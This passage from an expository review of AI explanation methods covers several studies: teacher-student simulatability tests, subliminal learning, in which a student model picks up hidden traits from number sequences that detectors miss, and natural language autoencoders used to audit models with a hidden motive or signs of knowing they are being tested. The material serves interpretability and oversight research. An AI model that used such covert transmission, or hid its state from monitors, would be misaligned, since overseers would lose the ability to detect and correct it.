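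The ranking of explanation methods also depends on the test. LIME's explanations barely helped the BERT students, but LIME came first on two tests that run the teacher on altered reviews. One test keeps only the highlighted words, and the other removes them. LIME produces its explanations by removing words, so it has an advantage on these tests.

It is unclear whether people learn from the same explanations as model students. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with highlights, then asked them to guess the teacher's labels for 20 more without highlights. The teacher had mislabeled half of the reviews, so workers couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews themselves. Their accuracy was 69% after attention highlights, 68% after LIME highlights and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, and 40 examples may be too few for anyone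 to learn how a model labels reviews.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, found better agreement between models and people, but with a different design. They trained a model to answer the questions that people would face in a user study, and the model saw the explanations during the test as well as in training. When asked whether raising one feature would raise a system's output, the model was right 99.7% of the time with LIME and 60.3% without explanations, while people were right 69.4% and 48.6% of the time. When the task was detecting a flaw in the training data, both models and people did better with two other methods than with LIME. Chen and colleagues therefore use trained models to choose which explanations to test on people, not to predict how accurate people will be, and they trust only large differences in the models'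 accuracy.

LIME's success here fits with its failure to teach Pruthi and colleagues' BERT students. LIME's scores approximate how the system behaves near one input, so a model that is given them during the test may be able to calculate the answer without learning anything that would carry over to inputs that come without explanations.

### A preference passed on through numbers

All these experiments assume that the student learns from the explanation's visible content, but that assumption is unsafe. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student trained on a teacher's outputs can acquire a trait of the teacher that has no apparent connection with those outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning.

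van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with freely available models. The teacher is an ordinary chatbot with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The experimenters ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a fresh copy of the same chatbot, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the replies. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt. Finally, both students answer neutral questions about their favorite animal.

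The effect varied widely by trait and model. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favor him, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait.

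Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It did barely better than guessing, scoring 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini examine such data and propose system prompts that might have produced it, with feedback on how well each prompt fit. In 20 runs, none of the final prompts named the teacher's preferred animal.

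### Why the student's relation to the teacher matters

Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Their attempts to pass traits between unrelated models mostly failed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe how this could work inside the network. A system prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, as a steering vector would. The shift makes the teacher favor cats and slightly changes which numbers it produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, which makes it favor cats too. When the researchers removed this direction from the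 teacher's activations while it was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. In another model, the same concept has a different direction that affects the numbers differently, so imitating the teacher's numbers doesn't transfer the preference.

A shared starting point helps a great deal but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the number experiment on many pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few students in that group gained far more, up to 61 points. Sharing a model gave no consistent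 advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the numbers the teacher wrote.

The training procedure can matter as much as the choice of model. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect could also depend on the wording around the question. One Qwen student answered "wolf" 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so "artifact" seems too strong, although the effect is sensitive to the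 setup.

A student can also fail to acquire a trait that its training data contain. Hu and colleagues developed a method that recovers a readable prompt from the numbers. Much as Hewitt and colleagues did for an invented word, they train artificial input vectors until the frozen model predicts the numbers well, then ask the model to describe those vectors. They build the description one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs on Qwen, the description named the right animal. As system prompts, the recovered descriptions produced the preference 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts. The method also worked on data from Llama models, even though students trained on those data had barely changed. Those students began to acquire the trait when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt.

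The recovered prompts are explanations in the ordinary sense, since a person who reads one learns what the teacher was told to love. The numbers transmit the same preference without explaining it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a still sparser signal, a judge model's scores for the student's own answers, is enough to pass on the judge's hidden trait.

This is a problem for any transfer test that trains the recipient on text from the source system. Suppose a flattering chatbot writes thousands of explanations of its own behavior, and a second copy of it becomes flattering after training on them. The explanations may be accurate, or the copy may have picked up the trait from incidental features of the writing. An experimenter could check by training another copy on lists of numbers the flattering chatbot generated, or on its explanations of something unrelated. If that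 copy also becomes flattering, the first result is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate. Using a recipient from a different model family would reduce this risk but not remove it, as Tang and colleagues' results show.

Tests that put one short description in a prompt are probably less exposed to hidden signals. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of the effect usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, and a phrase such as "answer in one sentence" has little room for a hidden signal. But the "lack" example showed that even a single word can affect a model in ways its meaning doesn't explain.

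## Rebuilding an internal state from its description

In a natural language autoencoder, the recipient rebuilds one of the source system's activations from a written description, rather than trying to behave like the source system as in the earlier tests. A computer can compare the rebuilt vector with the original, so nobody has to choose a behavior to look for or judge whether an answer displays it. However, the method trains the model that writes the descriptions together with the model that reads them, and the text may carry hidden information, as in subliminal learning. A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the description is true, or even that it means anything to a person.

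### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones. Each NLA describes the activations of a single layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the source system. Its two parts, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the source system.

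The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with a placeholder token for the vector. The experimenters replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. It is a copy of the source system cut off after the layer in question. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, without receiving the source text, and the experimenters take its activation at the last token. Because this activation comes from processing a description rather than the source text, a learned matrix and an added vector convert it into an estimate of the original activation.

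Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activation, h, and the estimate, ĥ, with all activations scaled to the same length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70. The score is much like the gap closed, with the average activation as the default and the original activation as the target.

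### Training the pair

Plain copies of the source system don't work as an NLA. The verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point to predict what comes next. They pair Claude's answer with the source system's activation at the cut. The verbalizer learns to write the answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. Claude sees only the text, so its answers are guesses about the activation. After this stage, the FVE is between 0.3 and 0.4.

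The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to a small reconstruction error. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the new descriptions. The NLAs evaluated in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

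This objective does not require readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. To discourage this, a penalty reduces the verbalizer's reward as its next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld point out that the warm start and the penalty, not the reconstruction test, keep the descriptions in fluent English.

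Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. If the reconstructor had relied on exact word choices that a person would overlook, these changes should have lowered the FVE much more.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

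In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before writing the second line.

To test the idea, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and added the difference to Opus's own activation at the line break. This is steering with a direction derived from a text edit. At a high enough steering strength, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering succeeded about half the time, and some of the endings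 were clumsy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so it might have made the model more likely to write about mice. A second experiment reduces this worry. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but a formula in its system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of one token in the formula. Steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the effect did not appear in the public version of the model.

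Šekrst and Geld accept the results but draw a weaker conclusion. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The results would then show that the state influences the answer, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward some output. They also note that this evidence comes from steering, not from the reconstruction score.

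Evidence from outside the NLA also suggests that the descriptions contain real information. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began to answer. This led the researchers to suspect, and later find, training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. In an auditing exercise, Anthropic had a model investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been given a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% without one.

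NLAs can reveal information that the source text doesn't contain. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used twelve modified copies of four open models. Each copy was trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The researchers gave the copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and used verbalizers trained only on the unmodified models. A copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the prompts were the same, a verbalizer that only inferred their contents could not have told the copies apart.

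But the same descriptions contain confabulations. The one for the rabbit couplet included a quote, "Wearing my white jacket", that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Readers therefore need a way to tell which statements to believe, and the reconstruction score is the obvious candidate.

### False statements with nearly the same score

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues against relying on that score, citing an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which two NLAs differed only in their warm start. For one NLA, Claude described the texts in the usual way. For the other, it identified the relevant features and then wrote something related but false. For example, when the text advertised a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the text traced the craft to fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Both NLAs then went through the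 same reinforcement learning. A Claude model broke their descriptions of new texts into claims and judged how many were plausible, meaning true of the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

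The NLA with the false start ended up with almost the same score even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the normal NLA, the score rose while the share of plausible claims fell by nearly two thirds.

The experimenters proposed two reasons. One is that a few true fragments may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up, and the last paragraph of an NLA description usually concerns the final token. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar result for a different model, Qwen3-8B, where a reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the source text and no description reached 0.64. Much of the score can therefore come from knowing which words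 the model has just processed, so an FVE of zero is a very lenient baseline.

The other proposed reason is that the false statements may vary predictably with the text. If a verbalizer mentioned Portuguese villages whenever a text was about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor could learn the connection and use the false statement as a label for that topic.

Training did remove statements that carried no information. In another version of the experiment, Claude ended every description with the opinion that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped this sentence completely within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up some of the limited space without helping the reconstructor. The objective therefore discourages statements that don't help the reconstructor, but false statements can still help it.

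These NLAs were small and trained on limited data, and even the normal one was much less accurate than the NLA for Opus 4.6. For Opus, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. The Opus NLA was the most accurate of the three but had the lowest FVE, at 0.61, which was below that of the NLA with the false start.

### Which state it is, and what the state does

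Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and explaining it shows why a description can score well while being false about what the state does. They imagine a description which says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and the second explains its role. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first part alone, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording changes the rebuilt vector.

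According to this argument, a true explanation may sometimes improve the reconstruction, but it gets credit for moving the vector closer to the original. A false explanation that moved the vector just as close would get the same credit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much individual claims matter by deleting them one at a time. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. Šekrst and Geld say this order is expected if the score measures closeness rather than truth, since a nearly correct claim still helps to locate the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited 1,517 claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changing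 single claims and measuring the drop in reconstruction quality. It reports that the reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false.

The deleted claims were all about the source text. The result therefore does not show whether the reconstructor can distinguish true from false claims about the model's reasoning, the claims an auditor most wants to check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof, because the verbalizer is a full language model and could make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains. They found that the rate of false claims about the text in the descriptions stayed roughly flat during training. They recommend reading descriptions for themes rather than details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighboring tokens, and confirming hypotheses with other methods.

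Šekrst and Geld reply that the descriptions that most need confirming are the hardest to confirm. For example, Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of coding benchmark problems, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to reduce these signs. A state that responded to artificial-sounding prompts or to the format of benchmarks would show the same pattern, so the comparisons don't confirm that the state is a belief about being tested.

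Their suggested remedy builds on the rabbit experiment. An auditor would edit only the part of a description that explains the state's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score gives that part no support. If it changes, the auditor can steer the source system with the difference and check whether the system behaves as the explanation implies. They would also list the two parts of a description separately, so a reader can see which one the score supports.

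### Swapping words without changing the score

Denamganaï proved a more general version of the objection. Suppose an NLA's description mentions Texas when the source system is working on the question about Dallas, and California when it is working on the one about Los Angeles. We could then change the verbalizer to write "California" wherever it would have written "Texas", and vice versa, and change the reconstructor to swap the two words back before processing the text.

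| | Original NLA | Altered NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Question put to the source system | About Dallas | About Dallas |
| Description that a person reads | "Texas" | "California" |
| Text after the reconstructor's swap | No swap: "Texas" | "Texas" |
| Rebuilt activation | ĥ | The same ĥ |

The same holds for any relabelling that keeps different texts different, however many words it changes. Write V for the verbalizer, R for the reconstructor, σ for the relabelling and σ⁻¹ for its reversal. The altered pair first applies V and σ, then σ⁻¹ and R:

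(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

The relabelling and its reversal cancel out. The FVE depends only on the reconstructed activation, so it is identical for both NLAs. But a person who believes the altered description will conclude that the model went through California to get from Dallas to Austin. Denamganaï also proved that how much a reader learns from a description depends on whether the reader and the verbalizer give words the same meanings. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a reader will learn anything true.

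The proof addresses what the score can rule out, but not what training is likely to produce. The warm start and the penalty both favor ordinary meanings, and Denamganaï acknowledges that the FVE and usefulness to a reader may correlate among NLAs trained in practice. Some verbalizers also named the secret words in plain English, which they could not have done with scrambled meanings. The paraphrasing tests provide only limited reassurance, though, because they would expose a code that depends on exact wording but could miss a swap that covered every expression for Texas.

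### Recognizing a conversation but missing a falsehood

Denamganaï tested what readers can learn in practice from the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, using more than 90 real chatbot conversations for each. For each conversation, a model wrote short true accounts, each covering one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example turning a story about "reality-shifting" into one about time travel. A judge model received the NLA's description of one activation from the end of the conversation and had to pick the true account from among the false ones. The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5.

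The lineup itself can give the answer away, for instance if all the false versions share an oddity. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with the description of a different conversation, and calculated how much the right description added:

gain = (score with right description − score with wrong one) / (1 − score with wrong one)

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. In an easier version of the test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, so the judge only had to recognize which conversation the description came from.

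A reconstructor can also act as a reader by turning the NLA's description and each account into vectors, then ranking the accounts by how closely their vectors match the description's. The table shows the results for Qwen's NLA. In the last column, only the true account is reworded.

| Reader and what it reads | Score for recognizing the conversation | Gain in rejecting altered accounts | Same gain, true account reworded |
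|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model, NLA description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, NLA description | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, NLA description | 0.806 | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Judge model, the conversation itself | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |

All the readers could tell which conversation a description came from, but the description did little to help them reject a false account of it. With Gemma's NLA, the judge's gain was about 25%, still far below what it achieved by reading the conversation. Rewording the true account reduced both reconstructors' gains so much that Denamganaï could not distinguish them from zero, so the reconstructors had probably been responding to the wording rather than the claims.

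Using Gemma's reconstructor on Qwen's descriptions tests whether Qwen's verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code. If they had, Qwen's reconstructor should have done better than Gemma's, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, but it did not. Gemma's pair does seem to share some private conventions. On the original wording, Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, though the advantage reversed when the true account was reworded. Readers of both NLAs struggled to reject falsehoods, so a private code is not the main reason for that difficulty.

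The results fit Šekrst and Geld's distinction, as does an earlier observation that Denamganaï reports. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

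The verbalizer may not be the only reason details are missing. A single activation need not contain every detail of a long conversation, and a simple statistical model working directly from Qwen's activations gained only 17% on the same lineups. In another experiment, however, the activation did contain the relevant information. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes only the activation as input, could distinguish cases where the hint had changed the answer from cases where it hadn't. It scored 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.72 on another, where chance is 0.5. But none of the 465 NLA descriptions mentioned a hint, and no reader of them gained more than 8%.

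Gemma's activations contained the information more clearly, with scores of 0.87 and 0.76, but none of its 630 descriptions mentioned a hint either. Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one token position, so hints might appear in descriptions of other tokens. The result is still consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that NLAs did not improve forecasts of how changing the prompt would affect a model's behavior.

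### Rewarding true claims and training for longer

If reconstruction doesn't reward true descriptions, developers can add a separate reward for truth. Bazzani and Mossing did this with an NLA for Qwen3-8B. A Claude model checked each description against the source text and several possible continuations of it. The verbalizer's reward rose for specific, correct claims and fell for false ones.

With this reward applied throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but apparently by becoming vaguer. One source text was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one with the extra reward wrote "likely university setting", which is more accurate but less informative than the correct name would be.

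Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps, after the usual 500, worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and a judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the source system's activations. But the reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text or its continuations. Claims about the model's inner state do not affect the reward, so they could become more accurate only as a side effect, which the experiment did not measure.

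Bazzani and Mossing also found that NLA descriptions can help a model report things it fails to report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of these questions, Qwen was more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the text. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions made up for a weakness in Qwen rather than adding information missing from the text.

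Such abilities don't always keep improving with training. Across 12 training runs, every ability that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for dating books and less likely to mention a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to math problems, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Recovery of secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found improvement on all five of their evaluations, so the effect of longer training seems to depend on what the reader wants to know. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that training replaces details useful to an auditor with others that help more with reconstruction. A developer who trained for as long as the FVE kept rising could therefore end up with an NLA that is worse at dating a text or explaining a calculation.

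## Teaching people what a model has learned

An NLA's score can rise while its descriptions become less useful to people, because the recipient that determines the score is another model. A more direct test of whether an explanation teaches people anything is to give it to them and see whether they act differently on new cases. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) did this with four of the world's strongest chess players. Other researchers have taught larger groups to plan ahead in a simple game and to judge a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye.

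### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. When it chooses a move, its neural network suggests promising options and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations.

Schut and colleagues wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, so they couldn't start from a list of known chess themes. Instead, they collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. The better move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

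For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with others that it rated lower. They ran the positions in each continuation through the network, recorded the activations at one layer, and looked for a vector v that separates the good continuation from the bad ones:

minimize the sum of the absolute values in v, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected one. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimizing the sum sets most of the numbers in v to zero, which is meant to remove irrelevant information.

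A vector can satisfy this condition for one position without representing any general idea, because the main layer Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers and a single position supplies few comparisons. They therefore looked for other positions in which the same vector satisfies the condition. They call these positions prototypes and use them as examples of the concept.

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In the 2023 version of their paper, vectors for known strategic themes met the condition in about 92% of cases not used to find them. Adding these vectors to AlphaZero's activations, a form of steering, could also help it solve puzzles on the same theme. These results support the method in general but are only indirect evidence for the newly discovered concepts.

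### Filtering concepts with an AI student

To find out which vectors were useful, Schut and colleagues ran a teacher-student test like the one Pruthi and colleagues used for classifiers. The teacher was the final version of AlphaZero. The student was an earlier version that could play chess but rarely found the right move in the concept's prototypes. They chose the latest saved version that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.

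The student trained on some of the prototypes, learning to match the teacher's probabilities for each move. The researchers then counted how often the student and teacher preferred the same move in other prototypes of the same concept. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the examples Schut and colleagues present, students trained on prototypes learned much faster than those trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

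The students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes seem to have taught them some general chess skill as well as the concept. Each student was an earlier version of its teacher, so its success is only weak evidence that a different kind of learner, such as a person, could learn the same concept.

A second filter looked for concepts that might be new to people. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from these directions:

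novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty score is only a rough guide to what people know, because a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely play positions that call for it.

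### Four grandmasters

The human recipients were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose a move in each puzzle without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random.

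The players received no verbal explanation of the concepts, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. They had to infer the ideas from AlphaZero's solutions. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are anonymous:

| Player | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's moves | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
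| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. By concept, scores rose for eight of the 13, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the natural move is to develop a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move, but after seeing AlphaZero's calculations called the alternative "clever as it provokes h6". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles at first, and later solved two of four new ones.

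Players described other ideas as "something new" and "not natural", and one called a position "very complicated". These comments suggest that the players understood many of AlphaZero's individual plans. It is less clear whether they learned what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element may not be obvious even to a reader who sees the solutions. They describe the concept in the bishop puzzle loosely, as improving one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses.

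Another concept involved giving up material for more space. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle for this concept before the lesson, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards. The player had considered the correct pawn move but rejected it because of a reply with Black's rook. In AlphaZero's calculations, that reply is a mistake because it leaves the rook on a bad square.

Some players may have learned more than their scores reflect. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. These players might have predicted AlphaZero's move correctly if the researchers had asked them to.

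### A new concept or just better chess

Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters had no control group. The final stage may have had easier puzzles by chance, since there were only four puzzles per concept. The players may also have learned the general lesson that the natural-looking move was usually wrong in this study. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, although they argue that players at this level already look for unusual moves.

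A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about other concepts before taking the same final test. If that group improved just as much, the gain would have come from seeing AlphaZero's play in general, not from the particular concepts.

The reported standard error also makes the result look more certain than it is. Schut and colleagues give an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the 13 concepts produced eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a total of 11 extra puzzles, which implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The improvement may still be real, and the researchers present the study as a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up.

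Even a large, well-controlled study of this kind would not show what the vector does inside AlphaZero. The players saw only strong moves and calculations that the researchers had used the vector to select. Such moves can teach a grandmaster something whether or not the vector represents AlphaZero's reason for playing them. Researchers could test the vector's role by suppressing it in AlphaZero and checking whether the program stops finding those moves.

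### Planning with a flowchart

*Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) reports experiments with hundreds of people, using written explanations and comparison groups. The source system was a computed strategy for a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. Each stop on a path adds or subtracts money. The amounts are hidden, but the player can pay $1 each to reveal any of them before choosing a path. A player with a good strategy pays only for information likely to affect that choice.

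The researchers computed the optimal strategy and recorded its choices in 64 games. The full strategy covers more than 16 million states of knowledge, so nobody could learn it as a list. Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, searched for a short logical rule that would reproduce the choices. Each time it failed, it dropped the group of choices hardest to describe and searched again, until it found a simple rule that still earned enough money. The researchers then translated the rule by hand into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.

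For example, when the largest amounts are at the top of the tree, a player following the flowchart inspects the top stops until one shows +48, the highest possible amount, and then starts climbing. This earns an average of 39.17 per game, compared with 39.97 for the optimal strategy. The simplified strategy falls further short when every level has the same range of amounts, earning 7.03 compared with 9.33.

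In three experiments, one group played ten games with the flowchart available and another played without it. Agreement measures how closely people's choices of what to reveal matched the flowchart. The score is the expected value of the best path given what they had revealed, minus what they had paid. The table shows medians.

| Version of the game | People without / with flowchart | Agreement without / with | Score without / with |
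|---|---|---|---|
| Largest amounts at the top | 78 / 79 | 46.6% / 74.1% | 33.25 / 36.80 |
| Largest amounts at the bottom | 70 / 76 | 44.7% / 65.7% | 22.85 / 24.45 |
| Same range throughout | 60 / 59 | 33.5% / 54.0% | 4.00 / 6.20 |

Agreement rose significantly in all three versions. The score also rose significantly in two of them, but not when the largest amounts were at the bottom. In that version, people already tend to look at the nearest amounts first, which is the right thing to do.

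With both measures, researchers can distinguish people who follow a strategy from people who merely do well. The chess study couldn't do this because it treated AlphaZero's move as the right answer. However, Skirzyński and colleagues measured agreement with the flowchart rather than with the optimal strategy, so high agreement shows that people can use the explanation, not that it is accurate. The evidence that it is accurate comes from the computer comparison, in which following the flowchart earned nearly as much as the optimal strategy in two versions and about three quarters as much in the third.

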